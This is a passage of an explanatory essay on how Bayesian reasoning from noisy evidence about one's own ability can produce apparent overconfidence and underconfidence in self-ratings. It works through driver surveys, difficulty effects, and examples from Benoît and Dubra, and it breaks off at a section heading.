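# Apparent overconfidence and underconfidence from noisy signals of one's own ability

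## What people say about their own ability, and the error usually read into it

People's ratings of their own abilities, taken together, seldom match those abilities. Most drivers place themselves above the median driver, though at most half can be. At juggling, people tend to place themselves below the median. Psychologists call the driving pattern the better-than-average effect, and they have generally read both patterns as signs that people misjudge themselves, but people who reason perfectly from imperfect evidence about themselves can also produce such patterns. In *Overconfidence?*, the economists Benoît and Dubra (2007) use the term "apparent overconfidence" for group data that look too confident, whether or not anyone has made an error. Apparent underconfidence is the corresponding term for group data that look not confident enough.

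The most famous data come from a survey that the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson published in 1981. Svenson asked 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden to compare their own driving with that of the others in the room. Some rated their safety and others their skill. In the instructions, he told them that "there is a least safe and a most safe driver in this room", acknowledged that the question was difficult because nobody knew how the others drove, and asked them to estimate as accurately as they could. Each person marked one of ten bands, from the bottom tenth of the group to the top tenth. Among the Americans, 88% placed themselves above the median for safety and 93% for skill. The Swedish figures were 77% and 69%.

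Larger studies have found the same result. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the survey online with 1,203 American drivers, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. Among those who answered in percentile bands, between 78% and 94% placed themselves above the median, depending on the question and the layout of the scale. The 78% is for skill, on a scale with a separate box for exactly average, which about 15% ticked. Only about 7% put themselves lower. The effect also appears outside driving. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 124 articles covering more than 950,000 people and found a standardized gap of 0.78 between how people rated themselves and how they rated their average peer, which is large for psychology.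 They also cite an older survey of a million American students taking a college entrance test, in which 85% thought they were above average at getting along with others.

Such figures seem to show that people misjudge themselves. Only half of a group can be in its top half, so if 88% claim to be there, at least 38 in every 100 people have put themselves in the wrong half. In their much-cited review *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) reasoned that these flattering self-views are unrealistic and illusory because "it is logically impossible for most people to be better than the average person".

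Most people can be better than average if "average" means the mean. In an example from Benoît and Dubra, ten people take a test, and one scores 0 while nine score 50. The mean is 45, so nine of the ten are better than average. This doesn't explain the answers of Svenson's drivers, though, because they ranked themselves within a group, and at most half of a group can be above its median.

The arithmetic shows that some of the placements are false, but not that anyone was unreasonable in making them, and this is the more serious gap. In *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, Chambers and Windschitl (2004) spell out the assumption behind the usual inference, that unbiased answers should centre on "average" because people who are below average should report that they are, and people who are above average likewise. This holds if people know where they stand. Svenson's instructions allowed for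 ignorance about the other drivers in the room, but Benoît and Dubra note that there is no reason to presume that drivers know precisely how safe their own driving is either. They know how many accidents they have had, but that is only a rough guide.

### Hard skills and easy skills

Vanity alone can't explain how people rate their own abilities, because they don't rate themselves highly at everything, as the psychologist Justin Kruger showed in 1999. He asked 37 Cornell University students to estimate their percentile rank among their classmates on eight abilities, four easy and four difficult. A separate group of students had rated their own skill at each ability, and Kruger used those ratings to measure difficulty. In *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) asked 240 American online workers to compare themselves with other online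 workers on the same eight abilities. The figures below are the mean percentiles participants gave themselves.

| Ability | Kruger | Korbmacher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 |

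Percentile ranks within a group average about 50, so a mean self-rating of 26.5 for juggling is as odd, taken at face value, as 93% of drivers placing themselves in the top half. Psychologists call such low self-ratings the below-average effect. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites a more extreme case, in which students facing a quiz on the native vegetation of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. When two people compete and one must win, their chances add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%.

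Korbmacher and colleagues also varied the difficulty of a task while keeping the ability the same. Participants who rated themselves at driving an automatic car in their home country gave a mean percentile of 66, while those who considered driving a manual car abroad, on the opposite side of the road, gave a mean of 41. Difficulty does not account for everything, though. People who considered saving a fifth of their income each month placed themselves about as high (63) as people who considered saving 3% (64), although they rated their task as harder.

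### Three kinds of overconfidence

So far "overconfidence" has meant thinking too well of one's rank. Researchers have also used the word for two other things, and Moore and Healy named all three, using a ten-question quiz as the illustration. *Overestimation* is thinking one's own score or ability is higher than it is, as when a student believes she got five answers right but got three. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when she guesses that hers was the best score in the class but half the class did better. The opposite mistake is underplacement. *Overprecision* is being surer of a belief than the evidence allows. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the students were too sure as a group, even though they thought poorly of their scores.

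The distinction matters because the three do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy had 82 students take eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some medium and some very hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, the students spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. More accurate forecasts earned them more money. On the easy quizzes they scored 8.86 on average and guessed 8.64. On the hard ones they scored 0.71 and guessed 1.50. They underestimated their scores on the easy quizzes, overestimated them on the hard ones, and were almost exactly right on the medium ones.

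Students misjudged their rank in the opposite direction from their scores. Moore and Healy measured overplacement as the lead a student believed she had over the other participant minus her actual lead. It was 0.48 of a point on easy quizzes and −1.36 points on hard ones. After a hard quiz, the typical student overestimated her score but underestimated her standing, so it makes little sense to ask whether she was overconfident without specifying score or standing. Across the eighteen quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64.

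Overprecision did not reverse at any level of difficulty. For each forecast, Moore and Healy found the range of scores to which the student had given about 90% of the probability. The true score fell inside that range only 73% of the time. The shortfall was greatest for forecasts students made before taking the quiz, when they knew least, and the range contained the true score 55% of the time.

### The explanations psychologists offer

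The most familiar explanation for the better-than-average effect is *self-enhancement*, the wish to think well of oneself. Zell and colleagues report that the effect is larger for traits people consider important, and that in one experiment it grew after people received bad news about their intelligence. Self-enhancement explains less well why people rate themselves below average at juggling. Kruger's explanation was *egocentric comparison*, in which people comparing themselves with others look mostly at how good they are in absolute terms and forget that everyone else also finds using a mouse easy and juggling hard. The students' ratings of their own juggling predicted the percentile they claimed very closely (a standardized weight of 0.89, where 0 means no influence), and their ratings of their classmates' juggling added almost nothing to the prediction.

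Another explanation is that people define an ability in ways that favor themselves. A cautious driver may take "good driver" to mean a careful one, while a fast driver may take it to mean one with sharp handling. Consistent with this, Zell and colleagues note that the effect is larger for vague traits than for precise ones. But if people do this, both drivers may be right by their own definitions, which would leave no mistake to explain. The effect also shrinks when researchers ask people how the average person compares with them, rather than how they compare with the average person.

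A researcher who uses self-enhancement or egocentric comparison as an explanation has already decided that there is a bias to explain. Zell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on what one knows best, oneself, may often be rational. To find out how much a bias is needed to explain, one needs to know what people would say about their ability if they made no mistakes of reasoning. The usual standard for that is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that determines how far evidence should change a belief.

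### Bayes' rule and a noisy test

Suppose everyone knows that one adult in five has a fine ear for music, but no one knows whether they have one themselves. A simple test is to hear a short tune once and sing it back. People with a fine ear succeed 90% of the time, and everyone else succeeds 30% of the time. Ana takes the test and succeeds. How sure should she be that she has a fine ear?

Before the test, Ana knows only that 20% of people have a fine ear, so she puts her own chance of having one at 20%. This starting belief is her *prior*. In the simplest models, everyone shares the same prior, which is the known distribution of ability in the population. A *signal* is any evidence a person has about their own ability, such as Ana's success on the test. Her signal contains *noise*, a part that does not reflect ability. For example, someone with an ordinary ear may draw an easy tune, or someone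 with a fine ear may lose concentration.

Now picture a hundred people taking the test. Twenty have a fine ear, and 18 of those succeed. Of the other eighty, 24 succeed. That makes 42 successes, 18 of them by people with a fine ear, so Ana should put her chance at 18 in 42, or about 43%. This new belief is her *posterior*. Bayes' rule is the same calculation written out in general form:

P(fine ear | success) = P(success | fine ear) × P(fine ear) / P(success) = (0.9 × 0.2) / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

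The vertical bar means "given that". By the same reasoning, the 58 people who fail should put their chance at 2 in 58, or about 3%.

Ana's success more than doubles her belief that she has a fine ear, but the belief stays under one half because ordinary ears are much more common. If she sings back a second tune, her belief rises from 43% to about 69%. With no noise at all (fine ears always succeeding, others never), everyone would know after a single tune which kind of ear they had. The usual inference about Svenson's drivers would be safe in that case.

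None of the hundred people has reasoned badly. Of the 42 who put their chance of having a fine ear at 43%, 43% do have one. Their beliefs are *calibrated*, meaning that among all the cases to which people give a certain probability, that same share turns out true. The hundred beliefs also average exactly 20%, the true share of fine ears.

Suppose instead that a researcher asks only "Do you have a fine ear?" and each person ticks yes or no, whichever is likelier. All one hundred tick no, since even those who passed have less than a 50% chance of having one. Twenty of them are wrong. A researcher who checked the answers would find that all twenty people with a fine ear had said they lacked one, and might attribute this to modesty. The apparent underconfidence comes from the *self-estimate*, the single number, rank or answer in which a person sums up a posterior that is spread over several possibilities.

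Svenson's form also asked for a single mark. Benoît and Dubra reserve the term true overconfidence for data that could not have come from people who start from a correct shared prior and follow Bayes' rule. If a group of such people knew how driving safety is distributed in the population, but had only the noisy evidence of their own years on the road to judge themselves by, how many would put themselves in the top half?

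## Working out how far a Bayesian population's self-estimates should spread

Some kinds of evidence from driving would lead exactly half of drivers to put themselves in the top half, and other kinds would lead a large majority to do so. Whatever the evidence, the probabilities that drivers assign to being in the top half must average one half, and their best guesses about their own ability must vary less than their actual abilities do.

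Both results hold for any large population like the singers, in which everyone starts from the known distribution of ability and updates on a noisy signal by Bayes' rule. Assuming that people know the distribution may be less demanding than it sounds. Benoît and Dubra point out that people can know the distribution of IQs without knowing their own IQ.

### Beliefs average back to the truth

Sort a large population of this kind by signal, so that everyone with the same signal stands in the same group. Because the posteriors are calibrated, each member's posterior matches the group's actual make-up, as it did for the 42 successful singers. To average everyone's posteriors is therefore to add up the make-up of the groups, and the groups together are the whole population. With θ for ability and s for the signal:

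Σₛ P(s) × P(θ | s) = Σₛ P(θ and s) = P(θ)

Averaging the population's posteriors recovers the whole distribution of ability, not just its mean. For example, the probabilities that drivers assign to being in the top tenth average 10%, however unsure each driver is.

Liang (2022) explains the same property from one person's point of view in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. Before the signal arrives, a person's expected posterior must equal their prior, since anyone who expected to become more confident should be more confident already.

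The only restriction that Bayes' rule places on such a population's beliefs is that they average to the prior. Liang proves that some signal can produce any set of posteriors that meets this condition. Suppose we want fifty of the hundred singers to end up 40% sure that they have a fine ear and the other fifty to be certain that they don't. These beliefs average 20%, which is the prior, and a test that passes everyone with a fine ear and three in eight of the others would produce them. Fifty people pass, and twenty of them have fine ears. No test could leave sixty people 40% sure and forty certain that they lack a fine ear, because the average would be 24%.

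The average belief in a real group can differ from the truth even if everyone reasons correctly. In a group of ten, luck alone can cause this. A larger group doesn't help if everyone's noise has a common source. For example, if the pianist happened to choose easy tunes that day and nobody knew it, most people would pass and the average belief would be well above 20%.

The prior also has to be correct, though a wrong one matters less as evidence accumulates. Test researchers often draw one value at random from each test-taker's posterior and call it a plausible value. In *What can we learn from Plausible Values?*, Marsman, Maris and colleagues (2016) note that draws from correct posteriors follow the true distribution of ability, which is another form of averaging back. They prove that even with a wrong prior, the draws approach the true distribution as the test gets longer. In one simulation,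 they gave 10,000 people abilities that followed a mixture of two bell curves, as if boys and girls differed, and computed the posteriors from a prior with a single bell curve. With forty questions per person, the draws had begun to take on the true shape. This doesn't protect people who have little evidence about themselves from a wrong prior.

### Best guesses bunch together

A survey usually collects one number per person rather than a whole posterior. The natural choice for that number is the *posterior mean*, the average of the possible ability levels weighted by the probabilities the person gives them, because it has the smallest expected squared error of any single guess.

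Write each person's ability as their posterior mean plus a remainder. Among people with the same signal, the remainder averages zero, because their posterior mean is the group's average ability. The remainder is therefore uncorrelated with the posterior mean, and the variances of uncorrelated quantities add:

variance of ability = variance of the posterior means + average variance left inside each posterior

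Var(θ) = Var(E[θ | s]) + E[Var(θ | s)]

The last term is zero only if signals reveal ability exactly. Otherwise, the best guesses have a smaller variance than the abilities themselves, whether or not the noise is normal or symmetric.

The singers example provides a small check. If a fine ear scores 1 and an ordinary ear scores 0, the variance of true ability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The posterior means are 0.43 for 42 people and 0.03 for 58, so their variance is about 0.04. The remaining 0.12 is the average variance of the posteriors. The standard deviation is 0.40 for true ability and 0.19 for the posterior means.

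Posteriors have to be narrower than the prior only on average, so one person's can be wider. Ana's variance rose from 0.16 to 0.24 when she sang the tune back, because the success moved her from fairly sure that she had an ordinary ear to unsure. Cook (2026), in *Posterior variance*, notes that unexpected data can widen a posterior in this way in one common model of successes and failures, whereas in the normal model every new data point narrows it.

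Beyond limiting the variance, *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a paper in economic theory, gives the full condition, which is that the distribution of posterior means must be a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. The tenth of the population with the highest guesses about themselves therefore can't have an average guess above the average true ability of the ablest tenth, and the same holds for any other share. This is because each guess equals the average ability of the people who make it, and no tenth of the population is abler on average than the ablest tenth.

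Statisticians who estimate many quantities at once call this bunching *hierarchical shrinkage*. Louis proved it for normal distributions in 1984, and Ghosh extended the proof to arbitrary distributions in 1992, according to *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011). Their theorem applies to the particular group being estimated, given its data, whereas the decomposition above describes a large population. In both cases, the estimates that are best for each person individually understate how much people differ.

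### The normal case

The amount of bunching is easy to calculate if ability and noise are both normally distributed. Suppose ability has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a tenth of people lie above 1.28 and a tenth below −1.28. Each person's signal is their ability plus noise, which is independent of ability and has the same mean and standard deviation.

Ben's signal is 2. He may have an ability of 2 and no luck, or an ability of 0 and a lot of luck, or something else that adds up to 2. Ability and noise have identical distributions, so he has no reason to credit one with more of the signal than the other. Among people with a signal of 2, the average ability is 1 and the average noise is 1. Ben's posterior mean is 1, half of his signal. This pull toward the prior mean is called *shrinkage*, and Liang gives the general formula, with μ for the prior mean, x for the signal, and σθ and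 σε for the standard deviations of ability and noise:

posterior mean = [σε² / (σθ² + σε²)] × μ + [σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)] × x

posterior variance = σθ² σε² / (σθ² + σε²)

The noisier the signal, the more weight goes to the prior. Here the prior and the signal each get a weight of one half. The posterior variance is also one half, whatever a person's signal.

The signals have variance 2, one unit from ability and one from noise. Each posterior mean is half the signal, which divides the variance by four, so the posterior means have variance 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The other half of the variance in ability is the variance within each posterior, as the decomposition requires.

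To have a posterior mean above 1.28, the cutoff for the top tenth, a person needs a signal above 2.56, which only about 3.5% of people get. About 3.5% also have a posterior mean in the bottom tenth, while 28% have one in the two middle tenths. The posteriors are correct, but a researcher who took these best guesses at face value might conclude that able people underrate themselves and weak people overrate themselves. Ben's best guess is below the top-tenth cutoff, but he still gives himself a 35% chance of being in the top tenth. A person with an average signal gives themselves a 3.5% chance. Across the whole population, these chances average 10%.

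The bunching is even stronger if people report the average of their possible percentile ranks, which is one reasonable way to answer a question like Kruger's. Only about 1.3% would then put themselves at the 90th percentile or higher. An uncertain person near the top could rank much lower but only slightly higher, which pulls their average down.

Suppose people skip the shrinkage and report the raw signal as their ability. About 18% would place themselves in the top tenth and another 18% in the bottom tenth. This is a real error, close to what Liang describes as base-rate neglect, which is judging a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence and ignoring how common it is to begin with. The error is detectable because self-estimates with variance 2 can't be the posterior means of people whose abilities have variance 1.

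The excess spread is easy to miss if the researcher measures ability with a test, because test scores contain noise too. If the scores also have variance 2, the raw self-estimates will seem to have the right spread. The correct comparison is with the variance of ability after removing the test's noise.

Self-estimates can also be inaccurate when exactly a tenth of people place themselves in each tenth of the population. In this model, that would happen if people reported how their signal ranks among everyone's signals. Someone whose signal is higher than 95% of the others would claim the 95th percentile, although the best estimate of their ability is lower.

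People's stated chances of being above the median in ability also vary less than the truth. With these numbers, each person's chance equals the share of people whose signals are lower than theirs, so a person whose signal is higher than 70% of the others is 70% sure. The stated chances are therefore spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which gives them a variance of 0.083. The truth, scored as 1 for people above the median and 0 for everyone else, has a variance of 0.25. The remaining 0.167 is the average uncertainty people still have after seeing their signals.

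### More noise and less

The noise standard deviation of 1 is arbitrary. The table gives the same quantities for other noise levels, with the standard deviation of ability kept at 1.

| Standard deviation of noise | Weight on the signal | Standard deviation of posterior means | Standard deviation inside each posterior | Posterior mean in top tenth | Raw signal above top-tenth cutoff | At least 90% sure which half they are in |
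|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 9.3% | 10.7% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 7.6% | 12.6% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3.5% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.2% | 28% | 1% |

As the signals get noisier, the share of Bayesian guesses in the top tenth falls slowly at first and then sharply, while the share of raw signals above the cutoff rises toward one half. With no information, everyone's best guess would be 0.

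The simulations in Wu (2005), *The Role of Plausible Values in Large-Scale Surveys*, give a rough idea of how much noise these rows represent. Wu simulated 2,000 students whose abilities had variance 1, gave them a twenty-question test, and repeated this a hundred times. Estimates that ignored the prior had an average variance of 1.46. The posterior means had a variance of 0.78, and random draws from the posteriors had 1.00, the true figure. With only three questions, the variances were 2.35, 0.36 and 1.00. By the formulas above, posterior-mean variances of 0.78 and 0.36 correspond to noise of about 0.53 and 1.3. A person with noise of 1 knows roughly as much about their ability as five or six such questions would reveal.

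The spread also depends on the test's difficulty. When Wu raised the students' average ability by two standard deviations and kept the same twenty questions, the variance of the posterior means fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Many students got nearly everything right, so their scores did little to distinguish good students from very good ones.

Wu also found that testing more students doesn't remove the bunching, but asking each student more questions reduces it. That is hard to do in school surveys. In the US national assessment of mathematics for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds, the full set of about 150 questions would take five hours, so each student answers only a fraction of it. Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez (2024), in *Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments*, explain that the organizations behind such surveys therefore publish several random draws from each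 student's posterior. They warn researchers against averaging a student's draws into one number, because that gives the right group mean but the wrong percentiles and the wrong share of students above a benchmark. A survey of self-ratings has the same defect if each person reports a posterior mean.

### Narrower, but not tilted

In every row of the table, exactly half of the people have a posterior mean above the median, which is 0, because the posterior mean is a positive fraction of the signal and half of the signals are above 0. Many people still place themselves in the wrong half (a quarter of them when the noise is 1), but equal numbers make the mistake in each direction. If Svenson's drivers had judged themselves on evidence like this, noise could have explained why some were wrong, but not why 88% of the Americans claimed to be safer than the median.

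A flattering prior would raise people's self-estimates. Suppose people know the true median but start out believing that they come from a group half a standard deviation better than the population. With noise of 0.5, 54% of them end up with a posterior mean above the median. The share rises to 64% with noise of 1 and 81% with noise of 2, because people rely more on their prior when the evidence is noisier. They update on the evidence correctly, but their prior is wrong.

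Lopsided evidence can also skew self-estimates, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a test only identifies the ablest 24% of people. Their average ability is 1.30, so all 24% have a posterior mean above the cutoff for the top tenth, which the full condition on posterior means allows. If the test instead identifies only the weakest 24%, the other 76% all have a posterior mean above the median.

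## Working out how many people can rationally expect to beat the median

Most drivers get through most years without an accident, so driving gives people lopsided evidence about their own skill. Benoît and Dubra build their main example on this. A large population has equal numbers of drivers with low, medium and high skill, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows their own skill. Everyone then drives for one period and learns whether they cause an accident.

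Out of ninety such drivers, thirty of each skill, the average result is this:

| | Low skill | Medium skill | High skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 6 | 18 | 30 | 54 |
| Accident | 24 | 12 | 0 | 36 |

Of the 54 accident-free drivers in the first row, 30 have high skill. By Bayes' rule, an accident-free driver has a 5/9 chance of high skill, a 1/3 chance of medium skill and a 1/9 chance of low skill. Drivers who caused an accident know they don't have high skill, and they put the chance of medium skill at 1/3 and of low skill at 2/3.

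Suppose a researcher now asks the accident-free drivers how they compare with the median driver, who has medium skill. They are more likely than not to have high skill. Their average chance of causing an accident is 2/9 (5/9 × 0 + 1/3 × 2/5 + 1/9 × 4/5), compared with 2/5 for the median driver. They are also more likely than a randomly chosen driver to have at least medium skill (8/9 against 2/3) and to have high skill (5/9 against 1/3). By any of these measures, the accident-free drivers, who make up 60% of the population, should say that they are better than the median driver.

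Of the 54, only 30 really are better than the median driver. The other 24 have placed themselves too high, but they have the same clean record as the 30 and no way of telling themselves apart from them. The population's beliefs still average back to the truth, a third for each skill level:

- high skill: 3/5 × 5/9 + 2/5 × 0 = 1/3
- medium skill: 3/5 × 1/3 + 2/5 × 1/3 = 1/3
- low skill: 3/5 × 1/9 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 1/3

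### Weak good news for many, strong bad news for a few

A majority of drivers can rationally expect to beat the median because good news is more common than bad news but changes beliefs by less. Suppose that a coin toss decides which medium-skilled drivers count as being in the top half. Before driving, everyone has a 50% chance of being in the top half. A clean record raises the chance to 72%, and an accident lowers it to 17%. Good news therefore moves 60% of the drivers up by 22 points, while bad news moves 40% of them down by 33 points. These changes cancel out because the average belief must stay at 50%.

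Because of this balance, the more common kind of news always changes each person's belief less. A survey that counts how many people place themselves above the median records only the direction of each change, so it shows a majority above the median when good news is common and weak, and a majority below when good news is rare and strong. With normally distributed ability and noise, good and bad news are equally common and equally strong, which is why exactly half of that population placed themselves above the median.

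### Any share short of everyone

The same mechanism can produce a figure well above 60%, such as the 88% of Svenson's American drivers who claimed to be safer than the median. Suppose drivers' chances of getting through a year without an accident are spread evenly from 76% to 100%, so that the median driver has an 88% chance. The better half of drivers have a 94% chance on average and the worse half 82%. Out of 10,000 drivers, 4,700 of the better half and 4,100 of the worse half have no accident that year. Each of these 8,800 drivers has a 53% chance of being in the better half, so if they have to say which half they are in, they should all say the better one. The 1,200 who had an accident put their chance at 25%.

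Benoît and Dubra prove that a test of this kind, which more able people are more likely to pass, can lead any share of a population between 0 and 100% to rank themselves above the median. Their proof uses a symmetric distribution of ability, so the result doesn't depend on the gap between the mean and the median that let nine in ten people beat the average in their test-score example. Data are *rationalizable* if some population of Bayesian reasoners with a correct common prior could produce them. By this standard, any share of people below 100% placing themselves above the median is rationalizable.

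In a large population, not everyone can rationally think they are more likely than not to be in the better half, because the average belief would then be above 50%. Almost everyone can, but their beliefs must then be very weak. For example, if drivers' chances of a clean year were spread evenly from 98% to 100%, 99% of drivers would have a clean year and place themselves in the better half, but each would be only 50.25% sure of it. In general, the surer a belief is, the smaller the share of a Bayesian population that can hold it.

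Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, conclude that finding that more than half of people think they are probably better than the median is not enough to show overplacement. The usual argument from Svenson's 88% therefore fails, but his drivers may still have reasoned badly. A test that people either pass or fail sorts them into only two groups, whereas Svenson's drivers placed themselves in ten bands, so a model based on such a test could match the number above the median without matching the rest of their answers.

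### When people know their ability exactly

The effect depends on people being unsure of their own ability. A Bayesian with a correct prior can be certain of having a particular ability only if nobody with a different ability could have received the same signal, so such certainty is always right. If everyone is certain, everyone places themselves correctly, and no more than half can place themselves above the median. Benoît and Dubra also prove that the effect fades gradually as people approach certainty.

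The driver example shows this if the drivers keep driving. In the table below, each driver's chance of an accident stays the same in every period, luck in one period doesn't affect luck in the next, and each driver reports the median of their belief about their own skill.

| Periods driven | Above the median driver | Same as the median driver | Below the median driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% |
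| 2 | 46.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 40.8% | 17.6% | 41.6% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 35.3% | 31.1% |
| Skill known exactly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

After one period, many drivers have a clean record, including many with medium or low skill. After ten periods, hardly anyone except the high-skill drivers has one.

This leads Benoît and Dubra to predict that older drivers, who have more evidence about themselves, should show less apparent overconfidence than younger ones, and that the better-than-average effect should be weak for abilities that are easy to measure. Don Moore, whom they quote, found that the effect is weakest for specific, public and measurable attributes, but the same pattern would appear if people defined vague traits in ways that flatter themselves.

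In the driver example, an accident should sharply lower a driver's self-rating. A survey that Preston and Harris published in 1965 seems to count against this. Drivers who had recently been in accidents rated themselves much closer to an expert driver than to a poor one, just as drivers without accidents did. Benoît and Dubra concede that the finding goes against their reasoning, but they distrust the answers because the drivers gave them in hospital and many faced serious legal and financial consequences. The police held 34 of them responsible for their accidents, and only 15 admitted responsibility. People in that position have good reason not to call themselves poor drivers, whatever they believe. But discounting the survey doesn't show that drivers do lower their self-ratings after an accident, as the example assumes.

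### Tests that everyone knows are easy or hard

The same reasoning can explain why people rate themselves high at easy tasks and low at hard ones. Benoît and Dubra imagine a trait called g-ability, which is spread evenly through the population from 0 to 1. Nobody has heard of it before, so each person starts out thinking that any level is as likely as any other. Everyone then takes a test that they know beforehand is easy. A person with ability t passes with probability 0.7 + 0.2t, so the least able pass 70% of the time, the most able pass 90% of the time, and 80% of people pass overall.

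People who pass should give each ability level a weight equal to its pass chance divided by the overall pass rate:

(0.7 + 0.2t) / 0.8 = 0.875 + 0.25t

The weight rises from 0.875 at the bottom of the scale to 1.125 at the top. The mean of this belief is the integral of t × (0.875 + 0.25t) from 0 to 1, which is 0.4375 + 0.0833, or about 0.52. So the best guess for each of the 80% who pass is that they rank slightly above the middle of the population.

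For a hard test that everyone knows is hard, the pass chance is 0.1 + 0.2t. Now 80% fail, and their mean is 0.48. The results for both tests are:

| Test | Result | Share of people | Mean of their belief | Median of their belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Pass | 80% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Easy | Fail | 20% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Hard | Pass | 20% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hard | Fail | 80% | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Failing a hard test should lower a person's best guess of their own ability a little, even if they knew that most people would fail, because the few who pass tend to be abler. Similarly, passing an easy test should raise it a little, because the few who fail tend to be less able. In a simple version of the model, where ability is the chance of passing and has a symmetric distribution, Benoît and Dubra show that the share of people whose best guess is above the median equals the pass rate.

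These results do not require Kruger's egocentric comparison. The people in the model know exactly how hard the test is and how ability is distributed, although uncertainty about a task's difficulty could add to the effect. In *Apparent Overconfidence*, the published version of their paper, Benoît and Dubra (2011) therefore hold that rating oneself above average on simple tasks and below average on difficult ones is consistent with purely rational updating.

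The model explains the direction of Kruger's results better than their size. If Bayesian students with a correct prior report the average of their possible percentiles, their answers average 50 at every level of difficulty, because their beliefs average out to the truth. In the g-ability example, the 80% who fail the hard test and the 20% who pass it have beliefs with means of 0.48 and 0.58, and the weighted average of these is 0.50. Students who report the median of their belief could average something other than 50, especially with more lopsided evidence, but after this hard test they would still average 49.9. A large majority can place themselves below the median when each is only slightly below it, but Kruger's students gave themselves a mean percentile of 26.5 for juggling, which requires many of them to place themselves far below it.

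The model also doesn't favor overconfidence over underconfidence. Benoît and Dubra acknowledge that there would still be a puzzle if people rated themselves above average regardless of the task.

### Nine native speakers and one learner

Some researchers have people bet on their rank instead of answering questionnaires, and the same arithmetic applies to the bets. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) describes a much-cited experiment of this kind by Hoelzl and Rustichini (2005). Participants voted on whether a bonus would go to the half of their group with the best scores on a vocabulary test or to each person who rolled a 4, 5 or 6 on a die. Hoelzl and Rustichini reasoned that since only half could win by the test, any majority for it meant some people had misjudged their skill.

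Benoît and Dubra give the example of ten people in a waiting room. Nine are native English speakers with an ordinary command of the language, and the tenth is a Haitian who has learned English recently. On an English test, the learner will almost certainly come last, so the other nine compete for five winning places. Each has a 5/9 chance and should vote for the test. If the test is on Haitian Creole, the tenth person takes one of the five places and the other nine compete for four. Each of these nine has a 4/9 chance and should vote for the die. In both cases the ten people's chances add up to five, the number of prizes.

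Nobody in this group needs a noisy signal, because knowing who is in the room is enough to justify a 90% vote for or against the test. The English test corresponds to an easy task, which most people do well and a few do badly, and the Creole test corresponds to a hard one.

Hoelzl and Rustichini told their participants whether the test was easy or difficult and showed them sample questions before the vote. When real money was at stake, most people voted for the test if it was easy and for the die if it was difficult, as the known-difficulty account predicts. When the money was imaginary, a majority voted for the test even if it was difficult. The account does not explain why imaginary money would change the vote.

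Protte ran a similar vote online with 272 people, and the results fit an explanation based on signals of ability better than one based on difficulty. Each additional sample question a person answered correctly made them about ten percentage points more likely to vote for the test, even after Protte controlled for the scores people expected for themselves and for the group. The difficulty people expected had no detectable effect on their votes. They rated the test harder than the original participants had rated theirs, but nearly three-quarters voted for it.

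### Two firms that each think they are better

In a very small group, everyone can rationally expect to come out ahead. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, argues otherwise, using an example of two firms deciding whether to enter a new industry where only the firm with the more skilled managers will survive. The firms share a prior, and Camerer concludes that they can't both think they are more likely to be the more skilled one. In Camerer's picture, firm A is better in one branch of the world and firm B is better in the other, and the firms can't believe they are on different branches.

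Benoît and Dubra show that they can both lean toward different branches. Each firm is equally likely to be the better one, and each takes a test whose result the other doesn't see. The better firm always passes, and the worse firm passes half the time. A firm that passes puts its chance of being the better one at

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

Half the time, both firms pass, and each is two-thirds sure it is the better one. The other half of the time, the worse firm fails and knows it is worse, while the better firm is still two-thirds sure it is better. The two firms' probabilities add up to 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. The shared prior requires only that these sums average 1, which they do.

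If the better firm passes 99% of the time and the worse firm 98%, they both pass together about 97% of the time, and each then thinks itself very slightly more likely to be the better one. This is possible because with only two firms, both can easily be lucky at once, whereas in a large population independent luck averages out.

Camerer accepts that firms with a common prior may have private information, and the example relies on such information. If two firms both passed and then compared results, each would go back to 50%, since the results would no longer favor either.

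## Testing surveys in which people rank themselves

Svenson's drivers each ticked one of ten bands, so his results also record how many placed themselves in the top tenth, the top fifth and so on. These figures can reveal true overconfidence, which the share who ranked themselves above the median cannot. How to interpret them depends on what a driver means by ticking a band.

### One belief, three ranks

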